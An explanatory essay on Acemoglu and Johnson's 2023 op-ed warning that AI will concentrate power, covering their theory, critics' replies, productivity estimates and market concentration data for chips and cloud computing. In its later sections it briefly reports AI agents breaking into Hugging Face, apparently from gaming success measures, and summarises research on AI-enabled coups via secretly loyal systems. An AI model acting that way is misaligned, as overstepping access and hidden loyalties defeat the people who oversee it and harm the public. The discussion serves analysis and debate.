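# Acemoglu and Johnson's "Big Tech Is Bad. Big A.I. Will Be Worse." and the concentration of power in AI

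## The op-ed's argument and the theory of power behind it

*Big Tech Is Bad. Big A.I. Will Be Worse.* is an opinion essay by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published in The New York Times on 9 June 2023. They warn that artificial intelligence is coming under the control of two companies, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet, and that political and economic oppression will follow unless other forces in society grow strong enough to check them. The essay condenses the theory in *Power and Progress*, their history of who has gained from new technology over the past thousand years, published a month earlier. In 2024 Acemoglu and Johnson shared the Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson for work on how institutions form and affect a country's prosperity.

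When the essay appeared, the public had been using OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for a little over six months, and Microsoft planned to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. In May, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had presented generative AI tools (systems that produce text, images or code on request) for email, spreadsheets and drafting text. Meta had started to give its AI code away. Acemoglu and Johnson mention this but give it little weight, because they thought every competitor remained far behind Microsoft and Alphabet. Competition between the two leaders did not reassure them either, because nobody outside the companies was imposing safeguards.

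### The argument in five premises

The essay goes from Mesopotamian scribes to the US Congress in a couple of pages. Its argument, put in order, is roughly as follows.

1. Control over information confers power. Most scribes in early Mesopotamia were sons of elite families. Clergy and nobles in medieval Europe used their literacy to shore up their standing. Later the people who ran newspapers and broadcasters decided what the public heard, and Facebook came to hold a similar position online.
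2. Generative AI takes even deeper pockets than textile factories and steel mills did. Most of its obvious opportunities have therefore gone to Microsoft, then worth $2.4 trillion, and Alphabet, worth $1.6 trillion.
3. Both firms pursue "machine intelligence", the aim of building computers that outperform people at their tasks, and both work under the doctrine that a company exists to maximise short-term shareholder wealth. Together these ideas lead them to replace workers.
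4. Karl Marx predicted that capitalism would end in monopoly, with oligarchs running the political system and keeping workers poor. The prediction failed for the nineteenth century because new firms kept upsetting old ones, workers formed unions and won political representation, and governments learned to regulate industry.
5. Those checks are now weak or missing. Forty years of deregulation have worn down both the unions and the government's capacity to regulate, and most members of Congress would rather not offend donors or risk national security.

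Acemoglu and Johnson conclude from this that, without intervention, a few companies will use AI to impoverish workers and control what people know, and that Marx's forecast may come true after all.

Acemoglu and Johnson use "countervailing power" to mean organised forces, such as unions, rival firms, voters and regulators, that can hold back whoever controls a technology. Their argument depends mostly on this idea. Like AI, steel was expensive to make, and steel magnates also wanted to cut their wage bills. On this account, the outcome changed in the steel era because other people pushed back. The op-ed's pessimism about AI is therefore to a large extent pessimism about American politics in 2023.

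The op-ed's claim about cost is less solid than it looks. In a Princeton webinar five days later, Markus' Academy's *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu doubted that AI needs big technology companies. He said firms had chosen to build huge models trained on the entire internet because they wanted to dominate the search market, and that smaller models for particular fields would have left room for many more entrants. If he is right, entry is expensive partly because of what the leading firms are trying to build, and a different aim would lower the cost.

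The op-ed gives no date or threshold for its forecast, so anyone who wants to test it has to supply them. Acemoglu (2023) partly addressed this in *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee that November, which described two possible paths for the industry. On one, openly available models and many small providers keep the market fairly competitive. On the other, a few companies with a lead in data and in large general-purpose models take a disproportionate share of the profits and gain more influence over the technology's direction.

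The forecast would look stronger if Microsoft and Alphabet, or some equally small group, kept their lead and took most of the profit, if companies used AI mainly to shed workers, and if unions, legislators and courts failed to change what the leading firms did. It would look weaker if newcomers overtook the two, if free models stayed close enough to the best ones for customers to switch, or if a law or a union contract forced a large AI company to change course. If five firms dominated instead of two, the op-ed would be wrong about the names but not about much else. A market that stayed concentrated while wages rose and politics stayed open would do the most damage to the theory, because concentration would not have led to oppression. A successful intervention would be harder to interpret, because the forecast applies only "without intervention". If Congress broke up Alphabet, that would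 refute the pessimism about weak checks but not the rest of the forecast.

### How wealth comes to steer technology

*It's time to rechart the course of technology*, a passage from Acemoglu and Johnson's book that MIT's business school reprinted, argues that the worst effect of corporate power is on the direction of technology. By direction they mean the kind of innovation that firms pursue, and in particular whether it replaces workers or creates new tasks for them. Economists usually object to monopolies for a different reason, which is that monopolists charge too much.

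The premise behind this is that engineers can develop any broad technology along several lines, and that their choice depends on a shared idea of which problem is worth solving. The book's example is the steam engine. Eighteenth-century engineers concentrated on engines in which condensing steam creates a vacuum and air pressure drives the piston. Jacob Leupold had described a better design, the high-pressure engine, in 1720. Engineers ignored it because they were focused on the vacuum engine, not because anyone had suppressed it. A century later, high-pressure engines were the standard.

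Acemoglu and Johnson argue that whose idea prevails depends on persuasion power, the ability to get one's ideas accepted and to set the agenda. Wealth and status increase it. Johnson, interviewed in EconoFact's *The Social Bias of Technological Change* (2023), agreed that talk of a "marketplace of ideas" is misleading, since people of high standing are heard first and can take a bad but catchy idea far. One of the pair's favourite cases is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French promoter whose success with the Suez Canal won him backing for a canal in Panama, a project that ended in mass death and bankruptcy.

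The result is a feedback loop. A founder who has made a fortune gets the attention of journalists, politicians and academics. Investors and researchers then adopt his view of what AI is for, and other companies buy AI because everyone believes they need it, even where another way of organising the work would have been more profitable. The resulting technology enriches the people who chose it, which gives them more influence over what comes next. None of this requires bad faith, and Acemoglu and Johnson think that technology leaders often sincerely believe that what is good for them is good for everyone. They call this group a "vision oligarchy", whose power comes from access and influence over opinion. When the IMF (2025) asked Johnson whether a Big Tech oligarchy was a real concern, he said that it was perhaps not one in the traditional sense, but that it was in the sense of who controls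 the vision for technology.

The book's clearest modern example is Facebook's 2018 change to the algorithm that ranks posts. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, and a few other executives and engineers decided to show users more posts from friends and family and fewer from news organisations, so that people would spend more time engaging with the site. They did not consult any of the company's almost 2.5 billion users. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the main effect was to spread misinformation and deepen political polarisation.

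Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) sets out a more formal version of the loop, which he developed with Robinson and Johnson to explain why some countries stay poor. A society's political institutions determine who holds formal power, such as a monarch or a majority of voters. The distribution of resources determines who holds power in practice, including which groups are organised, can sway legislators or can threaten unrest. Together, these two kinds of power determine the economic rules and the next period's political institutions, and the economic rules determine who has the resources in that period. A group that starts ahead can therefore use its position to tilt both institutions and resources further in its favour.

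Acemoglu adds that this can happen but doesn't have to, and that the same framework allows for change, for example when the threat of revolution leads a ruling elite to extend the vote. The op-ed's claim that "without intervention, this history will repeat itself" is stronger than the model supports.

### The productivity bandwagon and the British weavers

Much of Acemoglu and Johnson's book attacks what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that higher productivity ends up in everyone's pay. If that were true, it would hardly matter who chose the technology, so long as it made the economy more productive. The belief depends on two steps. First, firms that become more productive want to expand, so they look for more workers. Second, many firms looking for workers at once bid up wages.

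The first step confuses average productivity with marginal productivity. Average productivity is total output divided by the number of workers. Marginal productivity is the output one more worker would add, which is what an employer considers when deciding whether to hire. The book illustrates the difference with an old joke about the factory of the future, which employs a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog keeps the man away from the equipment. Output per worker is enormous, but a second man would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one.

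In the textbook case, a Cobb–Douglas production function, the average and marginal products of labour move together because the marginal product is a fixed fraction of the average. Automation can lower that fraction because machines take over tasks that people used to do. Suppose, for example, that output per worker rises from 100 to 120 while the fraction falls from 0.60 to 0.45 (invented figures). The marginal product then drops from 60 to 54, so each additional worker is worth less to the firm even though it is a fifth more productive.

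The second step can fail even when workers do become more valuable. A slave owner who wants more labour can use force instead of wages, which is how the cotton gin, which made cotton far easier to process, intensified slavery in the American South. An employer whose workers cannot leave does not have to raise wages to keep them. When a company earns unusually large profits, pay depends partly on bargaining, so workers with no union and no vote may get very little of the gain.

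Acemoglu and Johnson discuss British cotton in the most detail, and it shows the bandwagon both moving and stopping. Around 1700 it took more than 50,000 hours of labour to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn. By about 1795 machines had cut that to 300. The machines put many spinners out of work, but they also made yarn so cheap that demand soared for weavers, who still worked by hand at home. Weaving paid well, by some accounts 40 shillings for a four-day week. The economist David Ricardo, who formed his views in this period, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

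Then factory owners began to install power looms, which mechanised the weaving too. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) uses wage series that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910. The figures are in old pence ("d"), 240 to the pound.

| | Weekly wage, 1806 | Weekly wage, 1820 | Workers, 1806 | Workers, 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 240d | 99d | 184,000 | 240,000 |
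| Cotton factory workers | 121d | 124d | 90,000 | 126,000 |

By 1830 weavers' wages had fallen to 75d. Across the cotton industry, the most inventive in the country, the average wage fell from 200d in 1806 to 108d in 1820, a drop of about half after allowing for prices. A parliamentary committee reported that a weaver's weekly income bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, and 103 pounds around 1820.

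The power loom probably does not explain all of the fall in weavers' pay. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, and weaving was an easy trade to enter, so the growing number of weavers must have lowered pay to some degree. Acemoglu and Johnson's broader point still holds. The weavers had few other jobs to turn to, since spinning was already mechanised, the weaving factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, and no other industry was booming. They also could do little to defend themselves. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law forbade workers to bargain collectively, while employers in the same district could agree not to hire anyone who had quit. Ricardo changed his mind about machinery. In 1821 he added a chapter on it to his main work, and in a letter that year he wrote that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labor".

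Real pay in the cotton factories barely rose until about 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the later improvement to two changes. First, railways, heavy industry and manufacturing methods from the United States created new jobs in design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. Second, the balance of power shifted as Parliament legalised trade unions, abolished the laws that made it hard for workers to quit, and extended the vote to all adults between 1867 and 1928.

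The two changes overlapped, so the British record cannot show how much each contributed. Real wages across the economy began to rise steadily in the mid or late 1830s, when the railways were spreading and some thirty years before most of the political reforms. This timing suggests that new tasks started the increase and that unions and votes mattered more later. Historians dispute parts of this account.

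### Self-checkout and "so-so" automation

If automation raises productivity enough, the gains can make up for the jobs it removes. Goods get cheaper, people buy more of them, and other industries grow. Henry Ford's assembly line replaced the craftsmen who had built cars by hand, yet employment in the American car industry rose from a few thousand in 1899 to more than 400,000 in the 1920s, and the steel, oil and tyre industries grew along with it.

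A supermarket's self-checkout machine moves the scanning from a paid cashier to an unpaid customer. The shop sells about as many groceries as before at about the same price, so no one has a new reason to hire the former cashier. Acemoglu and Johnson call this "so-so automation": it replaces workers while raising productivity little. It often threatens workers more than automation that raises productivity a lot. A company may still want it because it lowers the wage bill and, as they note in the op-ed, gives management more power over the remaining staff.

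In July 2023 Johnson thought that much of the new AI was mediocre, good for producing middling first drafts. The theory does not depend on this judgment of the models available then. Industrial robots made factories more productive, but Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers gained little or nothing wherever companies installed the robots without also creating new tasks.

Acemoglu and Johnson want to replace the goal of machine intelligence with "machine usefulness", which means building computers that extend what people can do. Their model is Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. Acemoglu gave the senators the example of an electrician who diagnoses a rare fault using an AI tool that draws on records of similar cases. The tool raises the electrician's marginal productivity, which is what raises pay, and makes the electrician harder to replace, which helps in bargaining.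 Acemoglu and Johnson follow the same logic in the op-ed when they ask Congress to give individuals ownership rights over the data behind AI systems, protect privacy and restrain surveillance, and adopt a graduated corporate tax. The tax rate would rise with a company's total profit in dollars, which would give shareholders of the largest firms a reason to break them up.

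## What critics dispute, and how defenders reply

Critics have mostly addressed *Power and Progress* rather than the op-ed, but their objections apply to both because the op-ed rests on the same premises. Some critics think Acemoglu and Johnson exaggerate the danger from AI companies. Others expect far more from the technology than Acemoglu and Johnson do, and their arguments imply that the op-ed understates the danger.

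### Is persuasion a kind of power?

The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Book review* (2024), complained that the book's definition of power explains nothing. Acemoglu and Johnson define power as the ability to achieve one's objectives, and add that if two people want the same loaf of bread, power determines who gets it. Smith pointed out that on this definition, whoever gets the loaf had the power, so no outcome could show that something else was the cause. He also objected to classing persuasion with coercion. He could not see what anyone learns by putting a founder who wins over the public with articles and speeches in the same category as a slave owner who forces people to work. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that luck has a lot to do with which ideas catch on.

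The political scientist Henry Farrell (2024), in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon*, replied that Smith had mistaken a pattern for luck. Any one idea may succeed by accident, but people with money, contacts and prestige get a hearing far more reliably than others. Farrell used Smith as an example, since a blogger with a large paying readership changes more minds, on average, than a random commenter. He also cited research by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu on American judges who had attended seminars on free-market economics at resorts, which right-wing foundations had paid for. The judges' decisions changed measurably afterwards, and so did those of judges who worked with them. Farrell cared most about the feedback loop between influence and wealth, which Smith's review had left out.

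Smith and Farrell resumed their argument in the summer of 2026, after Smith republished his review. Farrell reposted most of his reply in July, and Smith answered in August with *The poverty of anti-tech thought*. Smith conceded that rich people can buy a louder voice and might use it to become richer and louder still, but he did not accept that persuasion is in itself power. He wrote that Americans put up with vast technology fortunes because they liked the iPhone and Amazon, and that calling this "power" makes their choices look illegitimate. *Power and Progress Is a Wrongheaded Critique of Tech Progress*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, similarly complained that Acemoglu and Johnson assume ordinary people want whatever progressive intellectuals want them to want.

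Smith's criticism of the definition is right, but the definition can be fixed. One can measure influence beforehand, by wealth, audience or lobbying budget, and then check whether it predicts who gets their way. The op-ed needs only this narrower claim, which Smith partly grants. His point about the iPhone is also weaker against the op-ed than against the book, because people chose their own phones, while a customer-service team has no say in the software its employer replaces it with.

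Smith also expects popular fear of AI and data centres to outweigh the industry's money, and thinks the government will probably partly nationalise the biggest AI companies. That would be awkward for Acemoglu and Johnson, because they would get the countervailing power they wanted only because the public had ignored the richest persuaders in the country.

### Choosing a technology before it exists

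Even if a few people do steer technology, it doesn't follow that anyone else could steer it better. Acemoglu and Johnson write as if companies choose between inventions that replace workers and inventions that create new tasks. Smith could not find a case in the book in which a union or a government had pushed a company from the first kind to the second. The American unions of the 1960s, which the book discusses, bargained for training on the new machines but not over which machines to invent.

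Smith also doubts that inventors know in advance whether their technology will help workers or replace them. The telegraph gave work to operators but took it from messengers. Acemoglu and Johnson count it as good for workers, yet they blame modern communications for sending jobs abroad. Chinese garment workers used descendants of Britain's power looms during decades in which their wages soared, and incomes in Bangladesh, which relies heavily on clothing, have tripled since 1990. Acemoglu and Johnson could answer that China had plenty of other new jobs and Britain in 1820 did not, which fits their theory. But they would then concede much of Smith's point, since nobody could have predicted what looms would do to wages by studying looms.

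Both sides of this debate cite the case of radiologists. In the mid-2010s, some leading AI experts thought hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon do the job, but demand for them then rose. Smith concludes that experts cannot forecast a technology's effect on jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson, who discuss the case in their book, conclude that people and software often do better together. The economist Joshua Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* (2023), took it as a sign that employers are less short-sighted than Acemoglu and Johnson fear.

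Economists also disagree about industrial robots, Acemoglu's main evidence that automation hurts workers. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), he and Pascual Restrepo compared local labour markets across the United States and found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Smith lists six studies with contrary results. In Canada and Spain, for instance, companies that adopted more robots also employed more people.

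Some of this conflict is only apparent, because a company that automates may grow by taking customers from rivals, which then lay people off. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo found this pattern in France. But it can't explain all of the conflict, because Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann looked at whole local labour markets, as *Robots and Jobs* did, and found that automation mostly raised employment. Smith adds that, in *Robots and Jobs* itself, companies' spending on information technology in general had either no effect or a positive one. This makes it harder to argue from robots to AI, because most AI is more like office software than a welding robot.

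Acemoglu and Johnson respond to the menu problem by arguing that nobody has to classify inventions one at a time, because relative prices, regulation and workers' bargaining power already influence what inventors develop. Gans, who finds this part of the book compelling, reports their evidence that companies in countries with stronger labour institutions made different choices about technology and stayed competitive. Other studies support the general mechanism. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found in 2004 that faster population growth increased pharmaceutical innovation, presumably because it enlarged the market. In a 2026 paper, Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott found more labour-saving patents in places where birth rates had been low and young workers were scarce.

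Smith disputes much of the 2026 paper, partly because its result for living standards across countries loses statistical significance when it controls for factors such as education and urbanisation. He also accuses Acemoglu of contradicting himself by arguing that a shrinking workforce is no cause for worry because automation will raise productivity and wages, while warning that automation pushes wages down and adds little to productivity. The two positions are compatible if automation helps where workers are scarce and the machines are good, and hurts elsewhere, but then the case against AI depends on which kind of automation it turns out to be.

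Some ways of steering technology require no forecasts. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese translation, Acemoglu proposes taxing labour and capital at the same rate. A tax system that favours equipment over wages already subsidises companies for replacing people, and ending that subsidy would not require a panel of experts to judge inventions.

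Smith would rather leave inventors alone and raise workers' share of income afterwards, through industry-wide wage bargaining or wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income. He notes that a wage subsidy would reward companies for technology that makes workers worth more, so he is closer to Acemoglu and Johnson than the tone of his review suggests. He and they differ mostly about politics. Farrell argues that the winners from a technology gain influence over what happens next, so a later settlement will reflect their interests. If he is right, the redistribution Smith wants may never come, but if the winners gain little influence, Smith's plan is simpler and probably better.

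### Strong models and small productivity gains

Gans admired most of the book but thought it was wrong about AI. He wrote that programmers using GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were already as much as 50% more productive in 2023, and that AI could cut error rates in many medical applications. He also argued that reorganising a workplace around AI is hard, so companies would do it only where the benefit was large, which would make so-so automation rare. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a company may find it worth reorganising just to cut its wage bill.

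Acemoglu quantified his doubts about AI's economic benefits in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI would take on by the cost saving on that work. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by 27% on average, which is about 14.4% of total costs because labour is only part of the total. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% rise over ten years in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. He then lowered the estimate to less than 0.53% because the experiments had covered tasks unusually easy for AI to learn.

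Those inputs predate the models of 2026, which may well take on more tasks and save more than 27% on each. But even if companies automated twice as many of the affected tasks and saved twice as much on each, the total gain would be only about 2.6% over ten years, or roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year. A boom would require AI to take over a much larger part of the economy's work, which Acemoglu does not expect soon. In his July 2026 essay, as Huxiu translated it, he predicted that AI would replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years because it was still far from reliable and versatile enough to automate whole jobs.

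The national statistics don't yet contradict Acemoglu. The economist Robert Solow quipped in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Acemoglu says the same of AI so far. He adds that several studies have found no significant rise in productivity at companies that adopted AI.

The gains from AI may come later. Acemoglu points out that electricity took decades to raise productivity. He also notes that the speech-recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95% accurate in 1997, yet consumers got almost no benefit from the technology for the next twenty years. He offers these examples as a warning against hype, but they are also a reason not to conclude much from two or three years of flat statistics.

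In August 2026 The Economist attacked Acemoglu's whole body of work under the headline "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". The left-wing magazine Jacobin, in *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026), summarised the charge on AI as being that he is too pessimistic to be credible. Much of the rest of the attack concerned his research on institutions. *Extraordinary Machine* (2026), an essay on the affair, grants that the data behind his most famous paper, on deaths among European settlers in the colonies, are poor, but this has little bearing on who will control AI.

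Acemoglu said The Economist's article felt "like a hit piece", as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'* (2026). Mutluhan Yıldız reports in *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt* (2026) that The Economist also printed a letter in which he wrote that if this was the best it could do against 33 years of work, then it was the critique that was unconvincing. These are good retorts, but they don't settle anything about AI. Even Jacobin, which took his side, called his proposals too vague. Smith thought most of The Economist's criticisms were justified but did not think they discredited him.

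Acemoglu's low estimate is a stronger objection to the op-ed than The Economist's criticism. If AI takes over about 5% of tasks in ten years, it can't impoverish most workers in that time, however little it adds to productivity. A collapse in wages would require much stronger AI than Acemoglu expects, so over that period the political oppression he and Johnson fear would have to come mainly from control of information and from the companies' profits.

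### If employers no longer need workers

Acemoglu thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, would be a disaster. If developers achieve it, he said, the result will be "Goodbye to democracy, goodbye to shared prosperity, goodbye to jobs", The Logic reported. Some AI safety researchers start from that possibility, and it undermines the op-ed's remedy. Strikes put pressure on employers because employers need the strikers, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do most of this work, unions and voters lose much of their leverage, and the history of the steel industry is no longer a guide.

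*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because they run on human labour and cooperation. Companies and governments could hand this work to AI one sensible, legal step at a time. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies instead of wages would have less reason to educate its citizens or to heed them. People could lose influence this way without anyone seizing power or any company holding a monopoly. Competition could make matters worse, because a company that kept people on for their own sake would lose business to one that did not.

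*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes a faster way AI could concentrate power. A coup today needs the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials might not refuse, especially if their developers have made them loyal to one leader, openly or in secret. A small group could also gain an advantage from sole access to AI that is very good at, for example, military strategy or hacking.

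Gradual disempowerment and a coup both differ from market dominance in the op-ed's sense. A dominant company still needs customers and staff, and a court can break it up. A break-up would do nothing about gradual disempowerment, which could happen with fifty AI companies. It might help against a coup, since no single group would have sole control of the best systems, but a secretly loyal system inside an army would be dangerous even in a competitive market. The plotters might also be in the government, which the op-ed wants to strengthen.

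Both scenarios assume AI that can replace people in nearly all important work, including policing and soldiering, and no such AI exists yet. People also have sources of leverage other than their labour. Politicians court pensioners, who have no labour to withhold. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil, and its governments remained accountable to voters after the oil money arrived. But pensioners live in states that other people's work pays for, and many oil-rich governments are not accountable to their citizens. The Norwegian case suggests that it matters whether strong institutions exist before the money arrives. For AI, that would mean building countervailing power while companies and governments still need people, which makes the op-ed's advice more urgent than Acemoglu and Johnson's own productivity forecasts would.

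### The race between companies and the case for competition

The op-ed deplores an unrestrained race between Microsoft and Alphabet, but it also recommends a tax meant to break up the largest companies, which would create more competitors. This isn't quite a contradiction, because Acemoglu and Johnson object to rivalry between companies that all want the same thing and do not pay for the harm they cause. In his July essay, Acemoglu names market concentration as one reason the industry is fixated on automation, because dominant companies keep out newcomers. On this view, more competition would change what companies build.

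Breaking up Big Tech might change the direction of AI development, but doesn't guarantee it. If Alphabet's successors all kept the goal of machine intelligence, more companies would be in the same race and regulators would have more to watch. The kind of competition Acemoglu and Johnson want therefore needs public rules, which can keep newcomers out.

Gans pressed this point in October 2026, when he answered a series of daily questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on Twitter. He later collected the posts as *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). The first question was about what Acemoglu calls "distorted intelligence". That summer, AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Acemoglu suspects that such behaviour is a by-product of training, in which agents learn to satisfy measures of success that nobody can fully specify. As Gans describes it, Acemoglu's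 remedy is to confine AI to safe domains and treat it more like a man-made pathogen than an everyday tool.

Gans, who discloses that he has a start-up of his own, objected that this would put experimentation "in the hands of the few". He argued that if governments had put up such barriers earlier, most people would not be using AI now and start-ups would have had no chance. The few would presumably include Microsoft and Alphabet, which can afford the legal costs.

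Gans would rather deal with harms as they appear. In *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a study for the journal Economic Policy, he argues that some harms, such as job losses, are hard to assess until people use AI in real markets, so society learns little by slowing down. But he adds that society must be able to reverse the rollout. If Farrell is right about the feedback loop, the power of a rich and well-connected company is much harder to undo than the release of a bad chatbot, which the company can switch off in an afternoon. Concentrated power would then be among the worst candidates for learning by trial and error.

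Gans agrees with Acemoglu that people in the labs impose their own preferences on AI models, and through them on everyone else. He mentions Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its Claude models without holding a public convention. Acemoglu raised the same issue in his second question, writing that if AI will change society as much as its makers say, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He was largely unpersuaded by opposing arguments, including the claim that rivalry between labs, or between the United States and China, provides enough discipline. So he wants newcomers in the market but does not trust them to restrain one another. To meet Gans's objection, he would need rules strict enough for the most dangerous systems and light enough that a start-up could afford to follow them.

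## Whether AI has concentrated in a few firms since 2023

Newcomers have reached the top of the AI industry since June 2023, which Acemoglu and Johnson did not expect, but most of them run their models on other companies' computers. Whether AI has concentrated therefore depends on which part of the industry one measures. Some companies design chips, others install the chips in data centres and rent them out, and labs use them to train models, which the public uses through assistants such as ChatGPT. A few firms do several of these things.

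### Chips

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal companies score 2,000. Because the shares are squared, one large company raises the score far more than several medium-sized ones with the same combined share.

Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics, ranks chip designers by the computing capacity they shipped in the last quarter of 2025, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The index is calculated from those figures.

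| Designer | H100 equivalents shipped | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5 | 4,290 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6 | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9 | 8 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares, is about 4,800. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, and a market split equally between two companies would score 5,000.

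A high concentration score doesn't prove that a company can abuse its position. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the supply chain, cites Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration may rise simply because efficient firms win customers. A company's power depends on whether buyers can go elsewhere, and Nvidia's largest buyers increasingly can. Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan's asset management arm calculated that Nvidia took 83% of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025, but only 39% of the future computing infrastructure that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have lined up, according to Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026). Past revenue and future contracts are different measures, so the drop may look steeper than it is. Nvidia still supplied about three-fifths of AI computing power in November 2026, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals,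 from AMD to Google* (2026).

Much of what Nvidia is losing goes to companies that were already enormous. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes how Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all design chips for their own workloads and have them made by one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC. It also makes Nvidia's chips, so more competition among designers has not reduced the dependence on TSMC.

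### Cloud services and computing capacity

Amazon held 26% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026). Their combined share of 61% was the same as in the third quarter of 2023, according to later Synergy figures in TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*, which also show a rise to 63% in 2025. Synergy's earlier estimate for the same quarter of 2023, in *AI Helps to Stabilize Quarterly Cloud Market Growth Rate* (2023), was 66%, which would imply a decline.

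Within the trio, Amazon has lost share and Google has gained it. The index for the whole cloud market is roughly 1,360, far below the figure for chips. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has entered the top ten, as has Anthropic. The three leaders' combined share has stayed constant, but quarterly spending in the market rose from $68 billion to $168 billion over the three years, so their combined sales rose from about $41 billion to about $102 billion.

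Cloud sales are only a rough measure of concentration in AI because they include a lot of ordinary storage and office computing. Ownership of AI chips has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its data omit some chips, but a rise of eight percentage points in under two years is probably too large to be explained by those omissions.

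The use of AI computing capacity is more dispersed than its ownership. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five labs with the most capacity together probably used less than half. The rest served other customers and purposes, from recommending videos to running smaller companies' models. The leading labs' share may grow substantially within a few years because their computing budgets are growing faster than the world's supply.

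### Why training costs favour a few firms

An AI model is expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy. If training costs F and serving one user for a year costs c, the average cost per user with N users is F/N + c. With invented figures of $1 billion for training and $20 for serving each user, that average is $1 billion/N + $20.

| Users | Training cost per user | Serving cost per user | Average cost |
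|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,000 | $20 | $1,020 |
| 10 million | $100 | $20 | $120 |
| 100 million | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $20 | $21 |

A newcomer with 10 million users must charge $120 to break even, while a leader with 100 million can charge $31 and still make money. Vipra and Korinek used this kind of reasoning in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) to conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several. They expected fierce competition among less capable models.

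By the same arithmetic, the advantage of scale becomes small once each firm has enough users. Five companies with 200 million users each would have an average cost of $25, only $4 more than a monopolist with all one billion, so a large enough market can support several firms.

Imitation helps newcomers more. A company that comes second can train on the leader's answers, copy published methods and skip the experiments that failed. Those experiments, rather than final training runs, used most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, according to an estimate that Epoch AI repeats in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a follower can match last year's best model for $100 million, it breaks even at $30 per user with 10 million users, just as the leader does with 100 million. A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model (whose trained parameters anyone can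 download and run) pays nothing for training, so rival hosts will push the price down towards the $20 it costs to serve a user.

Leading companies respond by training better models, so the real numbers are less favorable to newcomers than the invented ones. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and that about half its computing capacity in 2025 went to research and development. If the split stayed the same, research and development computing would cost around $25 for each of OpenAI's roughly one billion users. The fixed cost of competing at the frontier has therefore grown along with the market, leaving room for a handful of companies, though apparently more than one.

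### The lead that Microsoft and Alphabet lost

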